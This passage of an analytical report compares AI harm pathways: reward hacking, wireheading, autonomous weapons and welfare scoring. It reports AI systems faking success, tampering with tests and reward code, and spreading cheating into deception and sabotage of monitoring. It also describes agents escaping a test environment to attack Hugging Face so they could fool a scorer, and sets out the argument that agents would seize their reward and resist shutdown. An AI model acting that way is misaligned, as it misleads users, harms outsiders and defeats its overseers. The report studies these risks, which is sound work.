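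Some evidence comes from Transluce, an AI research organisation, which examined records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and actions that weakened monitoring or review. Rogero reports that it found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the sessions involved flagrant or highly consequential behaviour. False claims of success are especially likely to cause harm because they give users a reason to skip the check that would have found the fault.

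The Reward Hacking in the Wild project's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking and 43.4% as "overeagerness", in which an agent does more than the user asked for. The reward hacking share would still be below 10% if it included the separate labels for test tampering and faked measurements.

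The classifier rated 121 reports as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. These reports cover every kind of misbehaviour, so severe cases of reward hacking are probably much rarer. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a program that quietly gives wrong answers. Successful reward hacking is hard to notice, so a collection of complaints tends to undercount it.

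### Whether cheating spreads

Training that rewards cheating could strengthen a narrow habit in a model, such as skipping one type of test, or a broader tendency to break rules when that is advantageous. The broader tendency would be much more dangerous.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether training models on cheating that did only minor harm would make them cheat in more harmful ways. After this training, the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models only on tasks without oversight, and the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. However, all the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models only had to extend the behaviour to tasks much like those they were trained on.

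According to Rogero, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) found that learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that it was safe.

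Other studies have found weaker evidence that reward hacking leads to wider misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without developing severe misconduct. It also summarises an attempt by AISI researchers to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models. Those models consistently hacked rewards but showed inconsistent signs of wider misconduct. Reward hacking can therefore lead to worse behaviour but doesn't always, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

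A remedy called "inoculation prompting" may help explain the difference. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting a loophole is allowed, so if the model still exploits it, it is following instructions rather than breaking them. Rogero reports that this made cheating less likely to spread to other misconduct. If so, what a model learns from cheating may depend partly on whether training presents it as forbidden. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and it has known gaps.

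### OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the investigations. The agents were taking a cybersecurity exam whose creators suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time to work on it.

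About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many reports said instead that the agents were looking for the exam's answers.

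This was reward hacking because the score was a proxy for skill at the exam's tasks, and the agents tried to obtain it in a way that defeated the exam's purpose. The case also shows that reward hacking can harm people who never use the faulty work. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but the agents attacked its systems to get something that would help them cheat. Forlini notes that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have had more serious consequences. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened.

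Another incident is harder to classify. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. Unauthorised access isn't reward hacking in itself, but the breach would count if the agent had broken in to get a score it hadn't earned. If it was trying to complete a genuine request and ignored the limits of its authority, "overeagerness" would be a better description. Stricter limits on what an agent can reach would help in both cases, but better scoring would help only in the first.

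### From rats to reward tampering

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals press a lever to receive a small electric current. When the electrodes were in certain areas, some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, some rats chose the current over food until they starved. The current acted as a reward even though the rats weren't eating or doing anything else that normally produces one.

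Wireheading is the equivalent in an artificial agent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that an idealised reinforcement-learning agent that could alter its own inputs through a "delusion box" would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward. They also considered agents whose program could be changed from outside. Under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent would then behave exactly like one whose only task was to survive, because once it has the maximum reward, it can gain more only by receiving that reward for longer.

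Tom Everitt and co-authors later analysed the problem under the name "reward tampering". An agent might tamper with the rule that calculates its reward or with the information the rule uses. For example, a heating system that earns points for keeping a room at 20°C could rewrite the rule so that every temperature earns full points, or warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

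One proposed safeguard is to design the agent to judge future plans by its present reward rule. The agent would then gain nothing by rewriting the rule, because points awarded under a new rule would not count under the present one. But such an agent may have a reason to stop its developers from correcting the rule, since a corrected rule would lead it to act in ways that score badly under the present one.

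In an early experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, without having been trained to. The rate was very low and the setting was artificial, but the experiment showed that learning simpler kinds of cheating can lead a model to tamper with its reward.

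### When wireheading becomes dangerous

An agent that only stimulates itself is useless but mostly harmless. If a warehouse robot sets its own score to the maximum and stops moving, the owner loses a day's work and calls a technician. People would be in danger only if they depended on such an agent's work, as a patient depends on a ventilator.

Wireheading becomes more dangerous if the agent plans for future reward, because it then has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. Suppose it receives one point a day and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will switch it off. It can expect about 100 points in total. If it could reduce the chance to 0.1%, it could expect about 1,000. An agent that counted only today's point would gain nothing from preventing tomorrow's shutdown. To act on this incentive, the agent must also be able to recognise that people might interfere and to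 stop them.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops this into an argument about human survival. In the paper's example, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent may be rewarded for the number on the box or for the number the camera sees. The two have always been the same, so the agent's past experience can't show which explanation is right.

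Their argument from there depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can, so it will think of both explanations.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on that understanding, so it will test the explanations if a test is worthwhile.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
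4. Testing the difference costs little. The agent could briefly put a different number in front of the camera and see what reward arrives.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an outcome, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably bring it about. This includes lasting control of the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

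The test would show the agent that its reward follows the camera. It could then secure the highest reward by controlling what the camera sees and keeping people away from it. Some risk of interference or damage would always remain, so the agent could keep using more energy and materials to reduce it. People need some of the same resources to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would likely not survive if such an agent were deployed.

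The first two assumptions describe what "advanced" means, and the fourth is plausible in many settings. The fifth depends heavily on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that it fails for a system restricted to a few simple actions, but access to the internet could open up many complex ones. The sixth is reasonable for a contest between sides with equal resources. However, people would start with control of the electricity, the buildings and the hardware, which could be enough to defeat a more capable agent.

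Designers have the most influence over the third assumption and over how the agent plans. Cohen and colleagues discuss making an agent count only near-term reward, training it to imitate people, making it averse to risk, having it infer people's goals from their behaviour, and having it choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the one with the highest expected reward. They have concerns about all of these, but each approach shows that the danger comes from a particular kind of agent, not from every use of reward in training.

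### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The argument also assumes that the agent plans to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but the resulting system doesn't necessarily represent the reward or try to get more of it. A robot that earned points for putting rubbish in a bin might acquire a tendency to put rubbish in bins. If it never took control of its points during training, the training would not have strengthened that behaviour.

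Turner also argued that a system could understand wireheading and still avoid it. People know that certain drugs produce intense pleasure, but many refuse them because addiction would damage the things they care about. Similarly, a system that aimed to keep a house clean would have a reason not to become one that pursued only its points. Turner had earlier helped prove that optimal policies tend to seek power in most of the environments studied, but that result applies to policies that actually maximise reward.

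Defenders of the argument can reply that training may favour systems that aim at reward. A coding model that always writes careful programs will lose points whenever the scorer rewards something else, while a model that works out what each scorer rewards will do well with all of them. This advantage grows as the training tasks become more varied and their scorers more flawed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that the grader, which is whatever scores the model's work, preferred one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often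 the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. For example, if the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30% (invented figures), the gap would be 50 percentage points.

The gap generally grew over the course of reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed much flatter and close to zero. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. What the model had learned about the grader's preferences affected its honesty far more in a late version of o3 than in an early one.

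Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to reward hack changed far less. This fits their distinction between reward hacking and reward-seeking, which means adjusting behaviour to what the model believes the grader rewards. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit without representing the grader at all, as Turner's account would suggest, and a reward-seeking model can behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

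The results count against the strongest version of Turner's objection, since training did make one system more sensitive to what its grader rewards. They are weaker evidence for Cohen and colleagues' argument. Choosing a coding style to suit a grader is very different from seizing control of the grader and defending that control indefinitely, and the experiment didn't test whether o3 sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to seizing control, because they broke into another company's systems to influence a score. But they were trying to pass one exam, which an agent can do without planning to control its reward permanently.

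## Comparing causal structures and finding links

A model that wrongly labels a claimant as a fraudster makes the same kind of mistake as one that wrongly labels a farmer as a soldier. The claimant can appeal and may get the money back, but if the farmer is killed, the harm can't be undone. An analyst planning prevention needs to know where pathways to harm differ in this way, where they share a cause, and where one leads to another.

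### Ten features of a pathway

Chin describes catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- Entity: whether people, an AI system or both carry out the harmful act.
- Polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several cause it by interacting.
- Linearity: whether each cause simply leads to the next, or effects feed back and cascade.
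- Reach: whether the harm stays with the people directly involved ("internalised") or spills over to outsiders ("externalised").
- Order: whether the harm comes directly from the AI or follows from an earlier effect, as when AI causes mass unemployment and the unemployment causes unrest.

Prevention also depends on how long the harm goes unnoticed, how easy it is to reverse, and who can stop it.

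In the first table, people a system rates or attacks count as directly involved. This fits how Chin classifies a biological attack as internalised, even though the victims had no part in making the weapon.

| Pathway | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: wrong rating | Unintentional | Failure | Both | One | Linear | Internalised | First |
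| Scoring: control | Intentional | Success | People | One | Either | Both | First |
| Weapon: recognition error | Unintentional | Failure | AI | One | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Weapon: deliberate attack | Intentional | Success | Both | One | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Weapon: escalation | Unintentional | Success | Both | Several | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |
| Reward hacking: faulty work | Unintentional | Both | Both | One | Linear | Externalised | First |
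| Reward hacking: wireheading | Unintentional | Success | AI | One | Linear | Externalised | First |

| Pathway | Delay before anyone notices | Ease of reversal | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: wrong rating | Weeks for the person accused, perhaps years for the agency | Partial: money yes, a lost home rarely | The agency, courts, ministers |
| Scoring: control | Short for victims, long for outsiders | Poor: release doesn't give back the lost years | Mainly the government itself |
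| Weapon: recognition error | Minutes, or never if nobody investigates | None for deaths | The operator before launch; later only with a working link |
| Weapon: deliberate attack | Minutes | None for deaths | The attackers, or the other side's defences |
| Weapon: escalation | Possibly after the fighting has spread | None for deaths | Both governments, if they act in time |
| Reward hacking: faulty work | Minutes to years | Good for code, poor for injuries | Users and developers |
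| Reward hacking: wireheading | Perhaps not until the agent has control | Possibly none | Operators, before it has control |

Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that the method doesn't estimate probability or severity, so these tables can't be used to rank the pathways. They do show that a single label can cover harms with different causes. Chin classifies lethal autonomous weapons, like cyber attacks, as intentional harm from a system that works well. That fits a deliberate attack on civilians, but not a weapon that mistakes a farmer for a soldier, where the harm is unintended and the system has failed.

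### Matching prevention to the pathway

Deterrence works against deliberate attacks when the attackers expect to be caught, and it can also make a careless official more careful. It does much less against a government that rates its citizens for loyalty, because that government controls the police and the courts, so most of the pressure has to come from outside.

Better training and testing help when a system fails at its task, but they can make things worse when the harm comes from the system succeeding, as when it is used to score people and control them. Reward hacking involves both success and failure, because the system raises its score while failing at the intended task. Developers therefore need to fix the score before they train the system further.

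Appeal rights suit administrative errors because the victim is alive, the harm is partly reversible, and an authority can correct the error. None of these conditions holds for a missile strike. If nobody can reverse a harm, safeguards have to prevent it, and even an excellent compensation scheme does little to reduce the death toll.

Escalation needs another approach, because testing each weapon separately won't show how two of them will interact. Chin's example of a non-linear failure is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. One very large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all within half an hour. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices fall too fast. Two hostile armies have no higher authority to impose a pause, so they would have to agree on one in advance.

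Delay in stopping a harmful system increases the number of people it harms. Suppose a welfare program wrongly accuses 200 people a week for three years, or 31,200 people in all. Halving its error rate from the start would spare 15,600 of them. Leaving the error rate alone but stopping the program after six months would spare 26,000. In Robodebt, most of the delay came after critics had identified the problem, so better error detection would have achieved little unless somebody also had the power and will to act on it.

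### Whether anyone is to blame

Deterrence also requires someone people can fairly blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be no such person when a machine can learn. Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Both judgements assume that the person had some control over what happened.

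Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harm for which nobody is responsible. Many current AI systems stop learning before release, but their developers still can't predict everything they will do, so the argument applies to them too.

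Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers built it to make its own choices and warned the army that it might choose badly. The commander sent it but didn't control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be wrong. He did not apply this argument to the weapons of 2007, which he compared to artillery shells that may land off target.

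Sparrow supported the argument by comparing these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is at least negligent. Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap in responsibility. In their example, if engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody deserves blame for the deaths.

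The most persuasive reply is that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver is responsible for taking a known risk, despite having no control during the seizure. By the same reasoning, a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks civilians is responsible when it does. This leaves a gap in responsibility only where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

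Others have proposed ways to ensure that someone is responsible for what a weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever happens. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would divide responsibility along the military chain of command. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage", because a machine that can't bear responsibility can't take any away from its designers, deployers and operators. That is a good reply to a commander who blames the machine, but it doesn't show that someone deserves blame for every accident, as the bridge example makes clear.

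The gap is wider in some of the three cases than in others. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) helps explain why. It distinguishes blame for wrongdoing from three other things that can be missing: people's ability to explain their decisions to one another, a public body's duty to explain itself to citizens, and the awareness and motivation to prevent harm.

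In government scoring, the gap in blame is usually narrow. Robodebt, for example, didn't use machine learning, and people chose its method of calculation. The gap in public explanation is much wider. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion has moved from officials who met claimants to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Data also passes through many agencies, so a citizen may not know which one made the mistake. This is the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

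Whoever sends a weapon in a deliberate attack is responsible for the attack, so in principle there is no responsibility gap. It is hard to prove who sent the weapon and what they intended, but readable code like that from the Zaporizhzhia drone could help. The gap is wider when a weapon makes a recognition error that no reasonable test would have revealed. It is probably widest for escalation, where two systems may interact in a way that surprises both armies, although each government still chose to rely on such weapons.

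Blame for reward hacking depends on who knew about the risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But researchers now publish how often models cheat, so a developer can't plausibly call cheating unforeseeable, though a nurse who has never heard of it can. For wireheading, blame after the event may be useless because there might be no court left to assign it, so what matters is whether developers recognise and act on their duty to prevent it.

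### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to such an outcome. On the decisive route, an AI far more capable than people causes one abrupt catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

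A decisive catastrophe starts with a single system that can reach almost everything, and each gain in power helps it gain more. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many systems that each affect only part of society. Their effects combine and reinforce one another, and each disruption leaves society less able to repair the damage.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

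One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most disrupted economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that because people live in many different places and circumstances, a case for extinction has to explain why survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail. The 2040 scenario doesn't explain this. It better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, also mentioned by Kasirzadeh, in which people could survive an accumulative catastrophe.

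Among the worked cases, wireheading comes closest to the decisive route, because one agent secures its reward and people can no longer stop it. Scoring used for control is the best candidate for the accumulative route. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which surveillance provokes resistance and the government responds with more surveillance. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any sudden disaster, but only if they lost every realistic means of regaining it. Nobody has shown that scoring can remove all of those means.

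Wrong ratings are a weaker candidate. They may erode trust in government, but Robodebt ended in refunds and a public inquiry, which suggests that Australia could still correct its mistakes. Faulty work from reward hacking could accumulate if other systems built on it, since each would pass on the earlier error and might make it worse.

Most attacks by autonomous weapons fit neither route. Escalation is hard to assign to either one, because a war between nuclear powers could be abrupt and decisive even if no AI were more capable than people. A smaller war could also cause the collapse of a society that other disruptions had already weakened.

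The distinction matters mainly because it affects where to look for risks. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI like that used for nuclear materials. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. An office that audits welfare algorithms could be useful in that network but would be unlikely to notice a dangerous agent in a laboratory.

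### Links between the cases

One pathway to harm can be part of another. Suppose a tax authority trains a fraud model by rewarding it for the money it recovers. People who don't understand the accusation, or can't afford a lawyer, are more likely to pay a debt they don't owe. The model could raise its reward by flagging them instead of fraudsters. This reward hacking would injure people by giving them wrong ratings. A weapon could have the same kind of fault if its developers rewarded it for reported hits and it learned to select targets that were easy to report.

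Armies can also use scores to choose targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that an army system called Lavender had rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that people often spent only about 20 seconds checking each target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the system worked much like a fraud score, except that the penalty was death and the people marked could not appeal. Sparrow anticipated the problem of blame here too. A pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile makes the final decision, but bases it on a judgement that the pilot can't check.

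Several links can occur in one crisis. In Chin's example, an AI race raises international tension, and an authoritarian government then uses AI to carry out a cyber attack on another country's autonomous weapons.

Competition is a common cause of several pathways. Sparrow predicted that once one country had weapons that could fight without human approval, every other country would have a strong reason to follow. AI laboratories face a similar pressure when a rival is about to release a model and repairing a flawed reward would take another month. Competition explains much less about welfare scoring, because benefits agencies don't compete with one another. The pressure on the Dutch and Australian schemes came largely from a wish to recover or save money, so an agreement that slowed an arms race would not reduce it.

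Testing in unrealistic conditions is a cause that all three cases share. Amsterdam's welfare model and Project Maven's early models were both used on data unlike their training data, and a coding model can pass tests that don't resemble its users' problems. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system's actions can also change the situations it has to handle. For example, if a fraud model sends inspectors mostly to one neighbourhood, they will find most of their new fraud cases there, and the next model will be trained on those cases.

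When harms share a cause, one defence can work against several of them. Independent testing in realistic conditions would help against wrong ratings, recognition errors and faulty work. A reliable record of what a system did and why would help a claimant appeal, an investigator reconstruct a strike and a developer find a loophole. Neither would do much against a government that rates its critics, since the government could use the same tests and records to make its system more effective. Sharing a defence also means that one flaw can expose several institutions at once, for example if a hospital, an army and a benefits agency all rely on the same testing company.

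### Adding up linked pathways

These links affect the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that routes to catastrophe are neither mutually exclusive nor independent, so nobody can combine them without stating how they overlap. For two pathways, A and B, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The chance that at least one of two pathways causes a disaster is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both do, because the sum counts those cases twice. If each pathway has a 10% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, the combined chance depends on how likely it is that both do.

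| Relationship | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 1% | 19% |
| They never coincide | 0% | 20% |

Adding the two figures gives 20%, which is the highest possible answer and is right only if the pathways never occur together. With two pathways, the error is small unless they overlap heavily. With ten independent pathways at 10% each, adding gives 100%, while the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%.

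If two pathways share a cause, the chance of at least one disaster falls between the extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an intense AI race. Each pathway has a 42% chance of causing a disaster if the race happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't, and the two are otherwise independent. Each still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. The chance of at least one disaster is about 16.4%, compared with 19% if the pathways were fully independent. But the chance of both is about 3.6%, more than three times the 1% for independent pathways. Preventing the race would reduce the chance of at least one disaster to about 4%. An analyst who studied either pathway alone would underestimate this benefit.

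Expected harms can be added even when the pathways are linked, as long as each injury is counted only once. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, each would kill 1,000 people, and no one could die in both. The expected number of deaths is 200 whether the disasters always coincide (a 10% chance of 2,000 deaths) or never do (a 20% chance of 1,000).

Counting the same harm under two causes is a serious mistake. If a faulty score puts 1,000 innocent people on a target list and autonomous weapons kill them, one analyst may record the deaths under scoring and another under weapons. If the probability of this is 10%, the expected number of deaths is 100, but adding the two entries gives 200. One way to avoid this is to record each death under its direct cause, here the attack, and list the faulty score as an earlier step. The score still matters because correcting it could prevent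 all the deaths.

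## Measuring severity on a common scale

Analysts can add expected harms together only if they measure them all in the same unit. The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, while the Dutch childcare benefits scandal left families in debt, and some lost their homes. Ranking the two requires a scale that covers deaths, money and rights.

### A five-level rubric

Saeri and colleagues needed a common scale for their survey of 24 AI risks. Their rubric has five levels and describes what each level means for ten kinds of harm. The columns for physical harm, financial loss and rights are the most useful for the worked cases.

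| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor inconveniences at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands |
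| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Complete loss of rights, or a catastrophe across continents |

Level 3 in effect begins with the first death. Its term "casualties" often includes the wounded, but level 2 already covers injuries without deaths. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the rubric online, experts had to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

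Most of the columns come from work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The people who classified AI incidents for CSET agreed most about deaths and less about intangible harm. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might say it caused real distress.

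Hoffmann and Frase left severity levels for later work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a severity scale built on CSET's categories, and Saeri and colleagues drew on both Mylius's work and CSET's.

### Rating the three cases

The Zaporizhzhia strike is the easiest to rate. Three deaths make it "substantial", and nothing in the other columns clearly raises it.

In the Dutch scandal, the state had paid parents more than €1.7 billion under its two main compensation schemes by the end of 2025, an average of about €40,400 for each victim after a full assessment. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to questions from the Dutch parliament. If only 24,000 parents were real victims, compensation at the same average would total about €970 million.

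Compensation is a rough guide to loss, since about 60% of victims received a flat €30,000. But the total loss would be below $100 million only if 24,000 families had lost an average of less than about $4,200, which is hard to believe when some lost their homes. The financial loss is therefore "severe". The rights violations are probably "substantial", because they affected tens of thousands of people and the next level starts at hundreds of thousands. Under the highest-level rule, the scandal as a whole is "severe".

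The harm caused by AI could rate lower than the total harm. Hoffmann and Frase count something as AI harm only if it would not have happened without the system's behaviour. If families lost $1 billion in total, but less than a tenth of that because of the model, the AI harm would be rated "substantial".

Most reward hacks so far rate as "negligible". If a coding agent rewrites a test and a developer spends two days finding the fault, the loss is probably a few thousand dollars. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious and could reasonably be rated "minor" or "substantial", because investigating and repairing a break-in can easily cost more than $10,000 and sometimes costs more than $1 million. Cheating that researchers catch in a laboratory is a "harm issue", Hoffmann and Frase's term for an event that could reasonably have caused harm but did not.

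These ratings put the Dutch scandal above the strike, but the scandal covers years of decisions about thousands of families, while the strike was a single attack. One family's loss of €20,000 would rate as "minor", a level below the strike. A fair comparison needs the same unit for both, such as all the harm from each pathway over five years, which Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to consider.

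### The worst credible outcomes

A worst credible outcome is the worst result that informed people can trace step by step from the hazard and that no evidence rules out. For faulty work, it might be a flawed dosing program that spreads to 5,000 hospitals and causes one death a month in each, or 60,000 deaths a year. For each pathway that has a documented case, the table lists such a case beside a worst credible outcome.

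| Pathway | Documented case | Level | Worst credible outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: wrong rating | Dutch scandal | Severe | A poor country wrongly cuts off food aid, and thousands die | Severe |
| Scoring: control | Xinjiang's policing platform | Severe | A dictatorship that nobody can remove rates everyone | Catastrophic |
| Weapon: recognition error | None confirmed | – | A shared fault sends thousands of drones against civilians | Severe |
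| Weapon: deliberate attack | Zaporizhzhia strike | Substantial | Drone swarms kill tens of thousands in cities | Severe |
| Weapon: escalation | None | – | Nuclear war | Catastrophic |
| Reward hacking: faulty work | A coding agent fakes a repair | Negligible | Flawed software spreads through hospitals | Severe |
| Reward hacking: wireheading | None | – | Human extinction | Catastrophic |

The right-hand ratings are judgements, and the one for wireheading depends on assumptions that many researchers dispute. Still, the order changes a great deal between the documented cases and the worst outcomes. Scoring did the most harm in the documented cases, and reward hacking did the least. Among the worst outcomes, wireheading is at the top with escalation and scoring for control. Wrong ratings are a level below, because a country that makes terrible mistakes with its benefits can usually still correct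 them.

The documented cases aren't typical, because journalists and investigators concentrate on the largest scandals. Most people who were wrongly flagged probably just had to make a phone call or got a payment late. A welfare regulator and a foundation worried about extinction could agree on every rating in the table and still disagree about which pathway is worse, because the regulator cares about ordinary cases and the foundation cares about extreme ones.

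### Where the rubric misleads

Harms at the same level may not be equally bad. Saeri and colleagues suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, although the rubric rates all three as catastrophic. The top level also includes a "total surveillance state" but doesn't specify how large the state must be. Xinjiang could arguably count as catastrophic under that wording, and the highest-level rule would then raise the rating of the whole case.

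The financial column errs in the opposite direction. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, but the rubric rates the loss as catastrophic and that many deaths as only severe.

The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the original draft, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, but some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold. They decided against adding a sixth level to fill the gap because it would have made the survey more demanding. As a result, two experts who both expect a loss of $50 billion could choose different levels. The Dutch government has budgeted €11.3 billion to put the scandal right, which falls in the gap. That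 sum includes the compensation, so adding it to the families' losses would count some of the money twice.

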